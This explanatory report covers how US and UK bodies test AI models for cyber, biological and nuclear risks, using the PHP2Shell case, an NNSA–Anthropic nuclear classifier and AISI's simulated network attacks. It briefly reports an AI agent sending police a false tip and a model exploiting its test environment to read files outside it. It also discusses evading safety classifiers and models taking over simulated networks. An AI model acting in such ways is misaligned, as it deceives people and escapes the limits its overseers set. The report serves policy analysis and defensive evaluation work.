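# Government testing of AI models for national security risks, and the defences that AI companies cannot deploy alone

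## What governments test AI models for

Governments test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone attack computer networks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom each run a specialised testing office, and developers mostly cooperate with them voluntarily. Tests provide information about a model, but protection against what it can do often has to come from the people who maintain software, run servers or sell synthetic DNA, few of whom helped build or test the model.

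An episode from October 2026 shows how these pieces connect. PHP is a programming language from the 1990s that runs on web servers. It is used by just under 70% of the websites whose server-side language the survey firm W3Techs can identify, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. In August, researchers at the AI company Calif and at Wiz, Google's cybersecurity firm, found two flaws in PHP, later named PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Calif's team used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wiz team also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with its own AI agent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

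People played a large part in the discovery. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, researchers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In 2026, experts working with AI tools turned the weaknesses into a working attack. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said the bug had gone unaddressed because no human attacker could use it.

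Governments test whether AI models can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it. The assessment came out before Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws, reportedly using other models. The testers had measured a general skill and could not have known which flaw somebody would find with it.

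The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, released corrected versions on 21 October, but these protect a server only once its operator installs them. Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency advised organisations that could not update at once to consider taking their systems offline. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice, and 32 British government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Google's VirusTotal counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, and many of those machines have no one maintaining them.

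In the PHP case, private researchers found out what the models could do, but acting on the findings fell to a volunteer-built software project and to thousands of organisations that had no say in developing or releasing the models. Even if OpenAI had cut off every user of GPT-5.6 Sol that week, the flaws would have remained on the servers.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Gemini 4 Argon was one in October 2026. A model stops being a frontier model when stronger ones appear, even though its abilities stay the same.

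A *national security domain* is a field in which misuse of a model could cause mass harm or weaken a state. The main ones are cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear, and PHP2Shell falls in the first. Official lists vary. When the US government set up an interagency testing group in 2024, MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that its remit also included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI's description of its work, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks its unclassified evaluations focus on. Nuclear weapons are probably absent because a tester can check little about weapon design without classified knowledge.

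A *capability evaluation*, such as ExploitBench, tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it is allowed or inclined to do. Developers use *safeguards*, such as refusals, filters on questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account, to stop users from getting dangerous help. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it could have given a correct explanation. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST (2026) explained when announcing new testing agreements.

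One set of questions can test both a model's capability and its safeguards. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The share of correct answers measures capability. To assess safeguards, Scale's researchers also looked at whether a model recognised a question as possibly dangerous and whether it then answered anyway. In most cases the models did answer, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

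*Uplift* is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the other means open to them, such as search engines and textbooks. It can be calculated as the share of people who complete the task with the model minus the share who complete it using only those other means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices in 100 can carry out a laboratory procedure using the internet, and 30 in 100 can when they also have a model. The uplift is 10 percentage points. FedScoop defines uplift as assistance beyond the person's existing knowledge. By that definition, if only 5 in 100 could carry out the procedure from memory, the uplift would be 25 points. A highly capable model may give no uplift if everything useful in its answers is already in a library book. A question set such as DualChem provides evidence about uplift but does not measure it, because measuring it requires people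 to attempt the task.

Anyone can download, run and alter an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. A user with enough skill can remove such a model's safeguards by retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Capability, access and harm

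People arguing about dangerous AI often confuse claims about capability, access and harm. Capability is what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it. Access concerns who can obtain that performance in practice, which depends on who has the model, what its safeguards block and how much the computing costs. Harm is actual damage, which requires someone who wants to cause it and a target that cannot withstand the attempt. An attacker may also need money, materials or practical skill that no model supplies.

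PHP2Shell shows that the three can occur separately. By August, a few research teams had the capability. Access to exploits widened on 20 October, when Calif accidentally published a video of its own. People then posted code on the software-sharing site GitHub that they claimed would work against any PHP server. The PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, described the examples in circulation at that point as incomplete and non-working. Attack attempts nonetheless ran into the millions soon after disclosure. WIRED reported that the Foundation had still seen no successful attack three days after the patch.

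Within a few more days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws, without naming any victims. By then, researchers had recorded attackers running code on honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. The full harm was harder to establish. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. He also pointed out that the decoys offered attackers favourable conditions. Amazon's decoys had registered attempts about four days before the flaws became public, so some attackers may already have known about them.

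The distinction matters for policy because different measures work at different points. Government tests measure a model's capability, safeguards limit access to it, and patching a server limits harm even when an attacker has a capable, unrestricted model.

### How capability evaluations differ from other checks

A test of a model's inclinations examines what the model tends to do when it has several options. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* mentions an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps without human prompting, which sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Sending a message is a trivial ability, so the worry in this case is the agent's conduct. The two kinds of test also need different evidence. A capability tester can often check only the result, such as whether an exploit worked. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told AP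 that checking the final outcome, such as a correctly booked flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way, so a tester interested in conduct has to read the steps. Good conduct in a test gives limited reassurance about national security, since a malicious user may be able to prompt or retrain the model to behave badly, which is much easier than giving it an ability it lacks.

A security audit examines a company rather than its models. *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Under the accord, firms are to maintain internal monitoring teams, commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. A company might pass such an audit even if its newest model can write working exploits.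 The audit still matters for controlling who can use a model, because a thief who copies the model's parameters gets it without the company's account checks and filters.

Governments also assess whether AI tools they want to buy are accurate, reliable and safe for officials to use. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support such evaluation. CAISI's separate work on foreign models includes a search for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that could harm whoever relies on the model. These assessments concern harm to the user, whereas capability evaluations for national security concern harm that a user could cause. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may therefore be well worth buying and still pose a serious security risk.

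### The main government bodies

**CAISI** is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that, for now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one does in federal law. AP reported that by late 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

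CAISI chairs the **TRAINS Taskforce** (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which exists because much of the expertise needed to judge a model's answers is found outside CAISI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health as members. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), it and nine other national laboratories also joined.

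**The National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers foreign signals intelligence, makes and breaks codes, and advises on network defence, so it understands both how to carry out cyberattacks and how to defend against them. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires the NSA's director to use a classified benchmarking process to determine the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

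**The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and can set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix them. Private companies do not have to meet these deadlines. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA gave agencies until Thursday of the same week to fix those flaws.

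**The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)** is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. It maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Its staff and laboratories hold classified knowledge that testers can use to check what a model produces about weapon design.

**The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** is the British government's main office for testing frontier models. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers of its own, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while AP puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. The funding ratios differ mostly because only one counts a loan that CAISI received on top of its $10 million appropriation. Both imply that AISI's budget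 is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

**The EU AI Office** is a department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike CAISI and AISI, it is backed by legal powers, because the Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

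## Why companies cannot do all the testing themselves

AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, and their staff know those models better than any official does. The argument that governments should test them too rests on five claims:

1. Judging some capabilities takes secret knowledge.
2. Companies may not lawfully hold that knowledge, or may not share it with the staff who build safeguards.
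3. A company that judges its own product has a conflict of interest.
4. Only an outsider can compare developers on equal terms.
5. A state can act on a finding in ways a company cannot.

These claims support different conclusions. Where secrecy matters, people with security clearances have to take part in the testing. Avoiding conflicts of interest and comparing models fairly require an independent tester, but that could be a private body. Officials need only learn the results to use the state's special powers. The case for government doing the testing itself therefore depends heavily on secrecy, which matters much more in some domains than in others.

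### Nuclear weapons

The case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because US law treats information about them unlike any other secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *Restricted Data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Restricted Data is classified automatically, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, on the government's reading, an undeclassified detail of a bomb's design is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even someone who has never seen a government document.

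The courts have never settled how far this rule binds private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

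If a model trained on public physics papers proposes a detail of weapon design, an employee without a clearance cannot tell whether it is right, because she cannot see the documents that would settle it. If it is right, she may be holding Restricted Data, and anyone who passes such data on in order to harm the United States or help another country can face life in prison. She also cannot get the answer from a weapons designer, because the Energy Department's policy is that people with clearances should not comment on whether weapons information in public circulation is accurate.

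Private employees can legally see classified information if they have a clearance. Contractors run the national laboratories that design US warheads, so many of the government's nuclear experts are private employees. An AI company could obtain clearances for some of its staff, but they could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned. The company would still need a way to turn secret knowledge into a safeguard that engineers without clearances can build.

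Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and NNSA found a partial solution. In April 2024, NNSA experts began *red-teaming* Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous information out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Because the model ran there, the experts could ask it sensitive questions without showing them to the company.

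After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the steps. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing a weapon from those about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which labels conversations as concerning or benign.

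NNSA and Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples NNSA provided. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the process.

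In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, the 3.8% of all prompts that it mislabelled were the same prompts as the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed. Weapons prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test set (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could still, by chance, label all 80 correctly.

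Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a problem in real use, where conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 conversations in a million come from someone who wants a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous conversations, but reviewers would have to find them among roughly 1,000 false alarms.

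Anthropic saw some of this problem when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to show that they were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately alarming, however, and a careful weapons-builder would probably try to make their questions look like a student's.

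Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a more basic objection. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* reports that she called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She may be right about Claude, as Anthropic's account contains no finding on how much the model knew. But a model might also combine published facts into something that nobody has published. Only a person cleared to know the classified answer can check whether it has, so even confirming Khlaaf's objection would require such a tester.

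The collaboration soon ran into an unrelated dispute. Anthropic had planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber but none on nuclear weapons, which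 might be due to secrecy or a lapse in testing.

### Biology and cyber

Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data. US law controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, but scientists publish most of what they learn about them, so private experts can write demanding tests from the open literature. Anthropic developed two of its virology tasks with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science.

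Two kinds of knowledge are harder to find outside government. One is intelligence about who is trying to make a biological weapon and what is stopping them. If a group can already grow a pathogen but cannot keep it stable in storage, a model that helps with storage is more dangerous than one that explains ten steps the group has mastered. A tester without access to intelligence reports would not know which model to worry about. The other kind is practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and rarely write down. Government biodefence laboratories have some of it, although universities and drug companies have a good deal too.

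Experts also disagree about how much a model helps. Of three chemistry experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. The third scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Someone with access to the records of past state weapons programmes might be able to tell which rating was more accurate. Government testers can therefore add something in biology, but a company working with good outside experts can do much of the testing without them.

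Secrecy gives the state less of an advantage in cyber than in any other domain. A company can lawfully attack its own copy of a program for as long as it likes, and the result is usually easy to check because an exploit either works or fails. Some of the best judges are also outside government. The CyberWire reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found with the model's help. Mozilla did not need the government's help to judge Mythos "every bit as capable" as an elite human researcher.

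Unlike Mozilla, signals intelligence agencies know what foreign military networks look like from the inside, which attack tools other states have built and which undisclosed flaws those tools rely on. That helps them judge whether a model's skill with browsers would carry over to a weapons system or a power grid. But unlike NNSA, they cannot claim to be the only ones able to mark the test.

### Judging one's own product

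Companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models, because they also decide whether to sell them. This is a reason for outside testing even in cyber, where secrecy alone would not stop companies from doing most of the testing themselves.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and wrote the thresholds it used to judge the results. One threshold, CB-2, applies to a model that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now holds back new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that level. The conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic also chose most of the evidence and stood to earn money from the release.

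A conflict of interest does not prove dishonesty, and the system card contains admissions that a purely promotional document would leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Companies may also have an incentive to exaggerate danger, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. In *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security*, the security company Intel 471 complained that researchers without access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, could not check or reproduce Anthropic's claims, so the public was left with the company's conclusions about its own product. Independent testing protects against both exaggerating and understating a model's risks.

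Companies also struggle to compare their models fairly with their rivals' models. The figures for rival models in Anthropic's system card mostly come from the rivals' published results or from public leaderboards, and the rivals may have used different tools, more attempts or more computing power. A company is also unlikely to obtain a competitor's model with the safeguards removed. An outsider with that kind of access to several developers' models can give each model the same tasks and the same time.

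Outside testers can also be private organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. In a letter to two White House officials, US Senator Ted Budd described a "healthy and competitive ecosystem" of private researchers and benchmarking organisations with which leading laboratories regularly work (Budd, 2026). He also asked the administration to let government testers continue publishing. Private evaluators can specialise, hire quickly and publish without a minister's approval.

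Private evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. A developer can decide which evaluator to invite, which version of the model to provide and how long the work may last, and it may not invite back an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. Some evaluators also take payment from developers. Rules could reduce this dependence, for instance by letting a regulator assign evaluators and guarantee their access. With such rules, private testing could meet most of the need for independence in cyber and much of it in biology. For nuclear weapons, an evaluator would also need staff with security clearances and secure premises, which would make it much like a national laboratory.

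A private evaluator cannot acquire the state's power to act. A company that discovers a dangerous ability can delay its model, restrict access or strengthen its filters. Officials can warn power companies, order federal agencies to patch their systems, ask allies for help, investigate suspects and restrict exports. They could do all this after reading someone else's test report, so their powers are a reason to make companies report serious findings. Government testing also lets officials check a company's report before they take a disruptive step, such as asking hospitals to take systems offline.

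### Pay, leaks and political pressure

Critics of government testing doubt that the state can find enough good people. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies offer experienced researchers, and CAISI's budget is small. The shortage matters least in nuclear testing, because the experts already work for the weapons laboratories and an AI company cannot easily replace them. Borrowing them through the TRAINS Taskforce costs less than hiring engineers as good as the companies' own. The objection is stronger in cyber, where a small government team may do better to check a sample of a company's results than to repeat every test.

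Testing also creates new opportunities for theft. A model with its safeguards removed is valuable to spies and criminals, and each extra copy gives them another target. Testers can often avoid holding a copy by using the model through a service that the company controls. But the company may then be able to see their questions, and a list of the government's questions about bomb design would also be worth stealing. Nuclear testers therefore need the model inside a classified environment, while testers working from public material can usually leave it with the developer.

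Governments have lost dangerous secrets before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Good security lowers this risk but does not remove it, so a testing agency should hold only the models it needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

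Political pressure is harder to guard against. The order against Anthropic came from a dispute over military use, but it also put the nuclear safeguards work under review. Other developers might reasonably wonder whether a government test would be fair to a company out of favour. Budd wrote his letter after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He valued its publications partly because they compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Readers outside the United States may see this as a government grading its own industry's competitors.

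Published methods let others repeat a test and check the result. Testing by a second government also helps, as when British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 together. Neither works well for classified tests, because their methods have to stay secret. The public is therefore least able to check the government's findings in the area where government expertise is hardest to replace.

### When the tester wants to use the model

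The most serious objection is that an intelligence agency may be tempted to treat a model's dangerous ability as an asset. An agency that breaks into foreign networks, as the NSA does, has an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

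This conflict could distort testing. The NSA might keep quiet about flaws that a model finds so that it can exploit them. It might classify findings that hospitals or software companies need to defend themselves. Its director also decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, and a low threshold would give the agency early access to more of them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of these things with AI models, but most such evidence would be secret.

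An older case suggests why outsiders worry. In 2006 NIST, CAISI's parent body, approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had promoted. The NSA was a knowledgeable adviser, but it had a reason to want a weaker standard. The following year, Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output. After leaked documents in 2013 pointed to a deliberate NSA back door, NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

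People who want intelligence agencies involved argue that a tester needs skill at attack. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence. The NSA also has a duty to protect US systems, and it can hardly do that if attackers know more about new models than it does. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, to have a role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed about who should evaluate models.

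In Britain, by contrast, the NSA's counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The intelligence agencies can still use what they learn, but the institute, which is not part of the intelligence services, deals with the developer and also sees the model. It could therefore notice if the agencies ignored a danger to the public.

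The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* is a US government procedure for one part of this conflict. It governs what happens when an agency learns of a new software flaw that is not publicly known. If the government tells the software's maker, everyone can receive a patch. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use the flaw for spying, but so can anyone else who finds it. "Equities" means the interests on each side.

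The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the CIA. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the government decides to disclose a flaw, it normally tells the maker within seven business days. When it keeps a flaw secret, the board must review the decision at least once a year.

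Suppose NSA testers had found the PHP flaws first, while trying out a new model. Under its criteria, the board would have asked how widely PHP is used, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others were to discover the flaws and whether a patch would solve the problem. To judge the case for keeping the flaws secret, it would have asked what intelligence they could provide and whether the NSA could get it by other means. The argument for disclosure looks very strong because PHP runs on millions of servers, but its popularity would also have made the flaws attractive to spies, since foreign governments use PHP too.

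AI changes the calculation, mainly by making rediscovery more likely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities in a year. At that rate, an agency could expect many of its secrets to last. But that estimate dates from when finding such flaws took scarce human skill. If thousands of customers can run a model as good as the one the NSA is testing, they may soon find the same flaws the NSA does. A secret flaw then becomes less useful to the agency and more dangerous to everyone who runs the software.

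The number of flaws may also overwhelm the procedure. The US government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through it in 2023, according to an unclassified intelligence report that became public two years later. The report did not include the number the government kept secret. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single browser update. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of Mozilla's flaws may have been minor. But a board that discusses disputed cases one by one would struggle with hundreds at a time. The rules also allow confidentiality agreements with private partners that limit what the government can disclose, and a testing agreement with an AI developer could include such a term.

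The larger gap is that the process covers only flaws in particular products. Suppose a classified test shows that a new model can break into most kinds of industrial control equipment, given a day and a modest budget. Because that is a finding about the model, no board has to weigh the interests of the water companies that use the equipment against those of the agency that would like to exploit it. As Budd noted, Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A comparable review for findings about models would give the departments responsible for water, power and hospitals a vote on that decision.

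## How the tests are run

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards' *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Methods vary between domains, but most evaluations follow similar steps. The testers choose a threat, divide it into tasks and measure how well people do them. They then obtain a version of the model with reduced safeguards, try to get its best performance on the tasks, score its work and report the result.

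### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, to find out how far a model can get without human help. The test is limited to one *threat scenario*, which sets out who the attacker is, what they start with and what they want. In this scenario, the attacker is already inside the network and wants to control all of it, so a good score does not show that the model could have broken in.

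AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. According to NIST, the network has about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so exploiting one opens the way to the next. The steps let testers record partial progress. A model that usually stops at step 25 is more worrying than one that usually stops at step 3, although neither completes the attack.

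Testers also need a *human baseline*, a measure of how people perform on the same task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours, which gives officials an idea of how much skilled labour a model could replace. Such estimates can be too high or too low, and timing experts is better but expensive. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

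The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually with its safeguards reduced. The testers have to record which *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) they received, because the developer may keep improving the model without changing its name. Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, for example, got quite different results on "The Last Ones".

*Elicitation* is the work testers do to get the best performance they can from a model. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a *scaffold*, software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and lets the model try again. They also write its instructions, choose its tools and limit the number of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. On "The Last Ones", each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress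 as it neared that limit, so AISI expected that a higher limit would have improved its results.

Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If testers use clumsy tools or stop the model too early, the model may fail at a task that a patient attacker could get it to do. Testers can't detect this mistake from the score alone, because a badly elicited model and a weak one fail in the same way.

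AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times, because a model may take a different route each time it attempts the same task. It counted how many runs ended in a full takeover and how many steps the model completed on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of its ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

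AISI explained alongside these results why its simulation is easier than a real attack. The simulated network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that companies often use. A model is also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

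### Single skills and whole attacks

Testing single skills is quicker and cheaper than simulating a whole attack. AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking into websites, defeating encryption and taking a program apart to see how it works. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag", usually a short piece of text. The flag makes scoring simple.

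No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score may differ between the two reports because AISI changed the tasks or repeated the runs, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

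High scores on single skills do not guarantee success in a long attack. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish only about 3% of its runs (0.9 to the power of 32). To finish 30% of them, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. In practice, a model can retry a failed step, which is one reason a larger token budget helps so much.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 that AISI had first reported. The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it, but it had got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial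 equipment.

### Time horizons

A *time horizon* summarises a model's performance on many tasks as a length of time. AISI labels each of its short cyber tasks with the time a human expert would need. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model might take more or less.

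In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, which suggests that the rapid growth is not specific to AISI's tasks.

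By then the method could barely measure the limits of the best models, because testers can't estimate where a model starts to fail without tasks that it fails at. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

When AISI measures time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The limit lets AISI compare models from different years, but AISI deliberately elicits less capability than it could. A time horizon is therefore better evidence of how quickly models are improving than of the worst an attacker could do with a model.

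### A harder network

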